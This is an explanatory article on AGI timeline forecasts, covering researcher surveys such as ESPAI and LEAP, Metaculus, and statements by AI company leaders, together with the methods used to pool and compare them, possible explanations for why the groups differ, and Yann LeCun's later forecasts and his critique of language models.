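# Exceptions to the usual order of AGI forecasts from researchers, forecasting platforms and company leaders

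## What is the usual order of AGI forecasts, and what counts as an exception?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Nobody has settled how many tasks it must do, how well it must do them or whether it needs a body, so anyone who puts a date on AGI has to choose a definition first. Published dates come mainly from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting platforms (such as Metaculus and Manifold, where many people forecast the same question under written rules) and public remarks by the heads of AI companies.

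For several years, researchers as a group have tended to give the latest dates for AGI, people on forecasting platforms earlier ones, and company leaders the earliest. The combined forecast was about 2047 in a large 2023 survey of researchers and about 2033 on Metaculus in February 2026. The best-known company leaders have mostly named years before 2030.

Some people and groups are exceptions to the usual order. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years before founding his own company, expects human-level AI later than other industry leaders do. Some panels of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, have given later dates than AI researchers. Whether such a case is a real reversal depends on how each date came about.

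### How each source arrives at a date

The researchers' dates come mostly from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the 2023 round wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. AI Impacts records that each person answered once, in October 2023.

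Turning those answers into one year takes some arithmetic, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set out. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 80. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. That gave a function Fᵢ(t), the probability which person i assigns to the milestone arriving by year t. They then averaged the curves:

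F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the *median date*, the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, meaning that a forecaster or group gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived by then.

A group's median date in this sense can differ from its middle member's date. Suppose three researchers give chances of 90%, 40% and 20% that AGI will exist by 2040. The average is 50%, so the group's median date is 2040, although two of the three think AGI will probably arrive later. An analyst could instead take the median of the individual probabilities for each year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates that change as having a high impact on the numbers, with very low confidence that it would be an improvement. Replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves makes hardly any difference.

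Participants on a forecasting platform can revise their forecasts whenever they like, and the site recalculates the pooled figure. The main Metaculus question on AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, and both of those dates had moved two years later over the preceding year. A platform question also has resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it. The Metaculus criteria have four parts and include robotic manipulation, so "AGI" there has a fairly specific meaning that differs from what researchers considered in the survey.

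Company leaders follow no such rules. They make forecasts in interviews, essays or posts, choose their own milestones and wording, and usually give no probability. No one pools these forecasts, and a leader may replace one with another without explaining what changed.

### The order in numbers

ESPAI has two milestones for AI that can do everything people do. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. A year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164. The 13-year shift in HLMI was large compared with the one-year shift between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060.

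AI Impacts repeated the survey with more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that these researchers did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. (Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.) Respondents in 2023 expected a similar achievement in 27 years, or 2050. The four-year difference means little, because the two figures may not have been pooled in the same way. But on this item, at least, researchers showed no sign of moving their dates sharply earlier in 2024, as they had the year before.

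Researchers' best-known forecasts are old, but a more recent panel suggests that this is not the only reason their dates are the latest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, asked about AGI in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's median as 2050. That is 17 years later than the Metaculus figure from a few months before, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work.

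The leaders' dates are harder to set down in a row, because each leader dates something different.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That October he announced OpenAI's internal goals of having an AI system that works at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely to meet these goals.

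Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners across most relevant fields. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said at Davos in the same month that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be no later than 2027. He had earlier predicted much the same thing for the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists that earlier forecast as missed.

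| Who | When | Milestone | Form of the forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents | 2022 | HLMI | Pooled 50% chance | 2060 |
| ESPAI respondents | 2022 | Full automation of labour | Pooled 50% chance | 2164 |
| ESPAI respondents | October 2023 | HLMI | Pooled 50% chance | 2047 |
| ESPAI respondents | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | Pooled 50% chance | 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, four written conditions | Pooled 50% chance | 2033 |
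| Altman | January 2025 | AGI, no definition | "Probably" | By January 2029 |
| Altman, for OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Company goal | March 2028 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | "Could be" | 2027 or 2028, perhaps much later |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Remark without a probability | End of 2026, or 2027 |

Other reviewers have found the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s and that of the researchers in 2047. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's early results, reports that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the expert panel expected much slower progress.

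OpenAI's goal is easier to compare with researchers' forecasts than most of the leaders' remarks are, because ESPAI respondents also considered the job of an AI researcher. In 2023, their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do that job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043, as 80,000 Hours reports. OpenAI's goal for something very similar is 2028. The gap between researchers and executives is therefore wider on these nearly matching milestones than the headline dates suggest. Some of it surely reflects the two years between the survey and the announcement, when AI took on a great deal of research work. By November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI's date is also a goal rather than a forecast, and a company can sensibly set a goal that it expects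 to miss.

### Why "within a few years" is not a median date

Someone whose median date for AGI is 2033 thinks it as likely to come after 2033 as before. But someone who says "within a few years" might be nearly certain, might think AGI a little more likely than not by then, or might only mean that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Altman's "probably" comes closest to a median date, since it implies a chance above 50% by January 2029. Amodei's "could be as little as" implies almost nothing about his median date, since a person who gave powerful AI a 10% chance within two years could honestly say the same.

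In the researchers' pooled forecast from the 2023 ESPAI survey, the chance that machines would outperform people at every task reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A researcher who fully agreed with the survey could therefore have said in 2023 that this might happen within four years, which would have sounded much like an executive's forecast.

80,000 Hours tried to get around this by comparing the forecasts at a 25% chance of AGI instead of 50%. The dates were then 2026 for company leaders and 2027 for Metaculus, both as of January 2025, and about 2032 for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The order is the same, but the dates span only six years. The leaders' date is also the weakest of the three, because 80,000 Hours appears to have inferred the 25% from remarks that gave no number.

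Even when people give probabilities, their answers depend heavily on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years in which they would reach chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. For HLMI, the group asked for years reached 50% in 2040, and the group asked for probabilities reached it in 2057. The team did not know which version was more accurate and gave them equal weight, which produced the combined date of 2047. The 17-year gap between the two versions is larger than the 14-year gap between 2047 and the Metaculus median.

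### Two milestones in one survey, about 70 years apart

A single survey, conducted in one month, produced forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is much larger than the gap between researchers and platforms, or between platforms and executives. The organisers randomly assigned 1,714 people to the HLMI question and 774 to the full automation question, so a more sceptical set of respondents can't explain the gap.

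The definitions don't seem to explain it either. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, or will soon be able to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the combination senseless in *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*. He thought that the 2047 date was rather late but within reason, and that the researchers had been thinking more clearly about tasks than about occupations.

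Grace and colleagues called the result surprising and did not claim to know its cause, but they listed several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have estimated when society would actually adopt the automation, even though the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

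That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes it by describing full automation of labour as a milestone that requires both capability and economic deployment.

AI Impacts has since suggested, with moderate confidence, merging the two sets of answers into a single forecast, which would put the researchers' date well after 2047. Most comparisons use HLMI alone. Researchers come last either way, so the usual order holds, but the choice can affect whether a particular forecast counts as an exception. For example, a platform question with a median of 2060 would be an exception when compared with the researchers' date for HLMI, which is earlier, but not when compared with their date for full automation, which is more than fifty years later.

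### A test for exceptions

An exception is a case in which a person or group forecasts an earlier date than another group when the usual order would put that date later, or the reverse. It is a real exception only if it remains when the forecasts are for the same milestone, were made at the same time and use the same statistic. Otherwise, it is only an apparent exception.

Forecasts can be compared even if their milestones are worded differently. A strictly easier milestone must arrive no later than a harder one, so a consistent forecaster will give it the same median date or an earlier one. If a platform's forecasters give a later date for an easier milestone than researchers give for a harder one, the exception stands, and the mismatch makes the reversal look smaller than it is. An exception is doubtful when the group with the later date was also considering the harder milestone.

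Some forecasts can't be compared with others because they don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, doesn't define the term. Nobody can tell what the date refers to, so it doesn't clearly count as an exception, though an investor predicting AGI earlier than some company leaders would be an interesting one.

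The date of a forecast matters because everybody's views have been changing, lately within months. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes dates for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November everyone in the group thought it would likely arrive in 2027, because the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many other people revising their timelines in response to the same report. Comparing a forecast from before November 2026 with one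 from after it is therefore a poor way to identify an exception, and the Metaculus median of 2033 dates from before.

A median date should be compared with another median date. A 25% date will usually be earlier than a median, and so will a *conditional median*, which assumes that AGI arrives before some cut-off such as 2100 and so excludes the chance that it comes later or never. The mode, or single most likely year, also tends to be early in AGI forecasts, because AGI can arrive only a few years sooner than expected but could arrive many decades later. Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

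*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario, written outside the AI companies, in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. It notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by 2030. This looks like an exception because the outsiders' date is earlier than the executives'.

The forecasts date from about the same time. Their milestones differ, but superhuman AI is if anything harder to reach than AGI, so correcting for that would strengthen the case for an exception. However, the exception is only apparent, because the forecasts use different statistics. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their median dates were somewhat later. The executives' "within five years" was an outer limit with no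 probability attached. A person could hold both views at once, with 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the limit.

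## What explanations are offered for the order, and what does each predict?

Matching the statistics removes some exceptions to the usual order, as it did for *AI 2027*, but it doesn't explain why the order exists. People who study AGI forecasts have offered six main explanations. The groups may be forecasting different milestones. Company leaders may gain from giving early dates. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to join AI companies or forecast about AI in their spare time. Leaders may have seen models that outsiders haven't. Surveys may be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Finally, the groups may have different forecasting habits, and analysts may turn their answers into a single date in different ways.

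Several of these could be true at once. In its review of forecasts, 80,000 Hours mentions nearly all of them.

### Different milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, attributes the platforms' early dates partly to their questions' resolution criteria, which usually cover less than most people mean by AGI, so AI should meet them sooner. The review also points out that computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

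Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) reports that companies don't agree on a definition either. But it is often hard to say whose milestone is easier. 80,000 Hours considers the main Metaculus question too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, but also too lax because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight. Amodei's "powerful AI" sounds harder than the intellectual part of the Metaculus question, but his date is earlier. Different milestones can explain the gap between researchers and platforms more easily than the gap between platforms and leaders.

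If different milestones fully explained the gaps between groups, the gaps would disappear when everyone answered the same question. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey similar to this test, which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They surveyed several groups, including the 100 most-cited AI authors and people who had attended conferences on AGI. The overall median date was 2040. The AGI conference groups gave the earliest dates, so a shared definition did not remove the gap, although the survey is weak evidence about its size because there were only 170 responses.

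### Incentives

Forecasting an early date for AGI can help a company raise money, recruit staff and get attention. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into view* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thinks that warnings about the dangers of AI can serve the same purpose, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone else dependent on it.

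Incentives might also affect forecasting platforms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that people with stakes in AI companies could try to move prediction market prices to support a story about AI progress. This would be easiest on long-range questions, where few people trade.

Incentives can matter even if leaders are honest. People commonly underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), and Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, suggested that this might affect people trying to build AGI. Leaders' private forecasts should be later than their public ones if they are exaggerating deliberately, but the two should match if they are sincerely overoptimistic. Deliberate exaggeration also fits vague promises better than specific dates a year or two away, since everyone can see when a specific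 date has passed.

Both versions predict that the people with the most to gain from an early date will give the earliest ones. A leader who would profit from an early date but gives a late one is evidence against the explanation, and so is an outsider with nothing to sell who gives an earlier date than the leaders. Each person's incentives need to be checked, because someone whose company is developing an alternative to today's language models might benefit from saying that those models are far from AGI.

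### Selection

Leaders could also give early dates without exaggerating or having special knowledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to work for the companies pursuing them.

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on the general outlook they had before entering the field. Optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. Experts will therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge of AI would. The same bias may also make surveyed researchers' dates too early, though less so than the leaders'.

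The evidence for this comes from public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Among predictions made since 2000, Grace found that the median date given by AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median given by other AI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The comparison included only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic.

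AI researchers disagree so much that selection could easily have a large effect. According to AI Impacts, a quarter of the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey gave at least a 60% chance that machines could do all human tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave less than 1%. If a company hired only from the first group, its staff would forecast early dates even if none of them had changed their mind since joining.

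People also choose whether to forecast about AI on a platform, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Open surveys probably attract such people too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median date among entrants to its previous forecasting survey was 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

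#### Who answered the researchers' survey?

Selection could also distort ESPAI if the 15% who took part in 2023 had different views from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as likely as average to respond, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

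An imbalance like this changes the survey's date only if the missing people would have given different dates. The team found no statistically significant link between most of these characteristics and HLMI forecasts. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a representative survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date. About 39% of the respondents with a known background had studied in Asia. If such people responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share was about 46%. Multiplying the seven-point difference by 11 years gives a shift of less than a year. This estimate is crude, partly because living in Asia isn't the same as having studied there, but the effect is far too small to explain a 14-year gap between researchers and Metaculus.

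AGI enthusiasts don't seem to have answered the survey in large numbers either, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But comparing demographics can't rule out every bias, because two researchers with the same job, citations and nationality can disagree about AGI, and one may be keener than the other to fill in a survey about it.

The selection explanation would be less plausible if people recruited without regard to their interest in AI learned about the subject and then gave dates as early as the enthusiasts'. It would also be less plausible if company staff had forecast late dates when they joined and moved to early ones afterwards.

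### Private information

Company leaders see new models before the public does. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason to take their forecasts seriously, and adds that these leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they have been too optimistic. In 2015, Grace considered a similar possibility, that AGI researchers might be close enough to the work to see that AGI was near before the news reached others.

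If this is right, outsiders should move their own dates towards the leaders', but they have much less reason to do so if the early dates come from incentives or selection.

Private information also becomes public over time. When a company releases a model, outsiders can see roughly what its leaders saw some months earlier, so the outsiders' dates should follow the leaders' after a delay. A gap that lasts through several generations of models must have some other cause, unless leaders keep learning new things that point the same way. The explanation also predicts that insiders with similar access will give similar dates. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

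This explanation fits least well when an insider with full access gives a late date, or when an outsider with no access gives an earlier date than the insiders.

### Timing

Platform forecasters can react to a new model on the day it appears, while survey results may take years to come out. Results from the October 2023 round of ESPAI appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and as a journal article in October 2025. At the end of that month, AI Impacts still described the results of the December 2024 round as "coming soon", and it published them almost a year later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) took even longer to appear, reporting a median date of 2060 from a 2019 survey.

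However, the gap remains between forecasts made at about the same time. Grace and colleagues report a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The 2039 figure seems to come from a review published in January 2023, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. It was 21 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date for HLMI and 8 years earlier than the 2023 survey's.

An old survey should make researchers' forecasts look too late if people's dates have since moved earlier, and too early if they have moved later. Metaculus's forecast recently moved two years later, but this shift was much too small to close the gap. Asking everyone in the same month would be a clearer test. If the usual order still appeared, timing couldn't be the cause.

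### Method

Some forecasters start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and only then consider the details of the case. This tends to produce late dates, since nobody has built AGI and world-changing technologies are rare. It can't explain the usual order by itself, because platform forecasters are probably more likely than researchers to use base rates, yet they give earlier dates.

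The way researchers make forecasts may matter more. They are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and few have thought hard about the timing of AGI. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years until the area reached that level, compared with the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about HLMI. The two milestones differ slightly, but the result suggests that researchers might give somewhat earlier dates if they extrapolated more explicitly from recent progress, as many company leaders do.

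#### How the analysis changes the researchers' date

Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data, which AI Impacts published in December 2024, shows in detail how much the choice of curve and pooling method affects the results.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but usually not all three. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. These poor fits barely affect the pooled forecast, probably because most fits were acceptable and the worst errors were at the 10% or 90% points rather than at 50%.

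Pooling by the median instead of the mean made more difference. Among respondents who had to give a probability for fixed years, the mean chance of HLMI was 18% by 2033, 35% by 2043 and 55% by 2063, while the median was 10%, 30% and 50%. A minority who think HLMI is very likely pull the mean up in the early years, and a minority who still think it unlikely pull it down much later. Median pooling therefore makes the 20% date later and the 80% date earlier, with little effect on the 50% date.

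Comparisons at low probabilities depend more on how forecasts are pooled than comparisons of median dates do. The 80,000 Hours estimate that researchers gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2032 relies on the mean. Using the median would make the researchers' date later and widen the gap between them and the other groups.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
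| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and full automation of labour combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from combining the two milestones, more than from median pooling. When Adamczewski analysed the milestones separately with his own methods, he got median dates very similar to the original ones.

Other groups pool their forecasts differently. The AI Futures Project, for example, takes the median of its forecasters' median dates. Two groups whose members held the same views could therefore get different dates.

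Isolating the effect of forecasting habits would require asking trained forecasters and AI experts the same question in the same form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such a comparison from LEAP, in which the superforecasters' conditional median for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. If superforecasters rely more on base rates, their dates should have been later.

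### Which cases can separate the explanations?

Forecasts that follow the usual order do little to show which explanation is right. We would expect the head of an AI company to give an early date if leaders have incentives to exaggerate, if optimists become leaders, or if leaders have seen impressive unreleased models. When a platform gives an earlier date than a survey, the cause could be a difference in milestones, selection of forecasters, timing or method.

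Grace thought that the full spread of dates in each group might help her tell apart possible explanations for why AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The planning fallacy might shorten everyone's timeline by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers resemble the most optimistic part of the wider field. Expertise might produce a narrower range, or exclude dates that well-informed people could rule out. But these explanations predict similar graphs, and all of them roughly fitted the data.

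Exceptions can be more informative. If a company leader has seen the latest unreleased models and still gives a late date, that is evidence against the private information explanation, which predicts that access to such models makes leaders' dates earlier. However, that particular company's models might be disappointing. A late date is also evidence against the incentives explanation if the company is raising money on the promise of AGI, but it fits that explanation if the company benefits from doubts about its rivals' approach.

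If an outsider with no inside access and nothing to sell gives an earlier date than the executives, that counts against both incentives and private information as explanations. Selection could still explain the early date, because people who spend their time forecasting AGI chose to do so. If superforecasters give later dates than researchers on the same question in the same month, differences in milestones or timing cannot explain the gap. The remaining explanations are selection and method, which are hard to separate because superforecasters differ from researchers in both interests and habits.

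A single exception can't refute an explanation of an average difference. Suppose incentives make every leader's forecast five years earlier. A leader who would otherwise have said 2050 would say 2045 and still look like an exception. Exceptions are better evidence when there are several, or when the forecaster differs from their peers in only one relevant way.

| Explanation | Prediction | Exception that would weaken it |
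|---|---|---|
| Different milestones | The order disappears when everyone forecasts the same milestone | A platform gives a later date than researchers for an easier milestone |
| Incentives | Those with the most to gain from early dates give the earliest ones | A leader who would profit from an early date gives a late one |
| Selection | People who chose to work on AGI or forecast it give earlier dates than equally informed people who didn't | A panel recruited without regard to interest in AI gives earlier dates than AI enthusiasts |
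| Private information | Insiders give earlier dates, and outsiders follow once the models are public | An outsider without access gives an earlier date than insiders |
| Timing | The order disappears when everyone answers at the same time | A platform gives a later date than an older survey while dates are generally getting earlier |
| Method | Groups that rely on base rates give later dates, and using the same question and pooling narrows the gaps | Superforecasters give earlier dates than researchers on an identical question |

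## Why does Yann LeCun expect human-level AI later than other AI company leaders do?

Yann LeCun is the best-known company leader who expects human-level AI to arrive late. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, and he spent 12 years at Meta before founding the start-up AMI Labs. He thinks most AI companies are relying on the wrong technology, the *large language model* (LLM), which learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text.

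LeCun also argues that LLMs will never reach human level and that "AGI" is a bad name for human-level AI. These views are separate from his forecast. If a laboratory invented a better kind of AI next year and it soon reached human level, his forecast would be badly wrong even though he had been right about LLMs.

### What he has said about dates

In 2022 LeCun published a design for human-level AI. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that machines still lacked several abilities, including understanding how the world works and planning at several levels of detail. He said that getting all of these to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

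That October he sounded slightly more optimistic. He told an audience at the Hudson Forum that his own approach would take years to work, "if not a decade", and that human-level AI could be years to decades away. TechCrunch reported both remarks in *Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024). In January 2025 he estimated that widespread use of AI agents, which ought to be easier to achieve, was 10 to 15 years away, according to ETCentric's *CES* (2025).

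In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun predicted at Davos that human-level AI would arrive within ten years but not within the next year, according to a summary of his talk in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). The summary paraphrases him and may make him sound more definite than he was. A month later in New Delhi, someone asked him whether superintelligence, AI far beyond human level, would arrive soon. He replied, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

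In April, LeCun said that within five years, at the very best, people might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In May, he expected no human-level AI "for quite a while" (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). His remarks in October and November 2026 were about the weaknesses of current AI and gave no new date.

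| When | Milestone | LeCun's forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Human-level AI | At least a decade, probably much more | 2034 or later |
| October 2024 | Human-level AI | Years to decades | No clear limit |
| January 2025 | Widespread AI agents | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 |
| January 2026 | Human-level AI | Within ten years, but not next year | By 2036 |
| February 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly not in his lifetime | No year |
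| April 2026 | Human-level AI | At best, on a good path in five years | After 2031 |
| May 2026 | Human-level AI | Not for "quite a while" | No year |

LeCun gave no probabilities with these forecasts, so he has no median date in the strict sense. The forecasts also aren't very consistent. Taken literally, his remarks of March 2024 and January 2026 together allow only the years from 2034 to 2036, and he surely didn't mean to be that precise. If agents needed until 2035 to become common, human-level AI should presumably take at least as long, yet three months earlier he had allowed for less than a decade. He probably has a rough figure of ten years or more in mind and words it differently on different occasions. The figure was about ten years in both 2024 and 2026, so the date it implies has moved later, if anything.

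### Why he avoids the term AGI

LeCun usually says "human-level AI" where other leaders say AGI, because he thinks human intelligence isn't general. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive, and that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He doubts that any system could be completely general, because theorems in machine learning imply that a learning system can learn only a small share of all possible tasks efficiently.

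LeCun uses "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, to mean the kind of intelligence found in animals and people, which need not reach human level. His company is named after the term.

LeCun's dismissal of AGI does not affect when he expects human-level AI. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, so it would be wrong to record his forecast as "never".

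### Is he an exception to the whole order?

LeCun doesn't expect human-level AI before 2031 even if everything goes well, which is clearly later than Sam Altman's date of January 2029 or Elon Musk's of 2027. The gap with Dario Amodei is less certain, because Amodei allowed for a much later date. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also allowed for a date after 2031. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis gave five to ten years at the same Davos meeting.

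Some of the disagreement comes from different milestones. For LeCun, a human-level machine must be able to handle the physical world, and he often mentions that people can clear a dinner table by age 10 and learn to drive at 17 in a matter of hours. Amodei's powerful AI could win the equivalent of several Nobel Prizes without doing any physical tasks. A person could expect Amodei's milestone in 2028 and LeCun's in 2036 without contradiction.

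But LeCun also rejects Amodei's milestone of powerful AI, which Amodei has described as a country of geniuses in a data centre. LeCun called that idea "complete BS" on the Big Technology Podcast in 2025. So at least part of the exception is real, although he didn't say when, if ever, such a system might exist.

Compared with researchers, LeCun isn't an exception. His view in March 2024 that human-level AI would take much more than a decade was compatible with the ESPAI median of 2047 for HLMI. In January 2026 he forecast human-level AI within ten years, which is at least 11 years earlier than the survey median. HLMI is somewhat harder to reach than his milestone because machines must also be cheaper than people, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

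LeCun's remarks in early 2026 fit a date in the early or middle 2030s, and the Metaculus median at the time was 2033, so it is unclear whether he expected human-level AI earlier or later than forecasting platforms did. He breaks the usual order mainly because he expects it later than other executives do. The same views would have seemed fairly optimistic coming from a researcher who didn't run a company.

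### Why he thinks predicting text is not enough

LeCun's technical argument begins with planning. Before acting, people can imagine what an action would do. They do so with what he calls a *world model*, a system that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. If sₜ is the state at time t and aₜ is the action, a world model is a function f such that

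sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A machine with a good world model could plan in situations it had never encountered. To tidy a bedroom, it would start from the messy room, use the model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, and choose the sequence whose result came closest to a tidy room. Babies seem to build such models by watching and experimenting. LeCun told Manyika that most six-month-olds don't know that unsupported objects fall, but that ten-month-olds do, after a phase of throwing their toys off the highchair.

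An LLM instead learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the text so far. It chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A pure LLM never compares whole courses of action against a goal. LeCun accepts that newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive kind of search. He wants machines to search through abstract descriptions of the world rather than strings of words.

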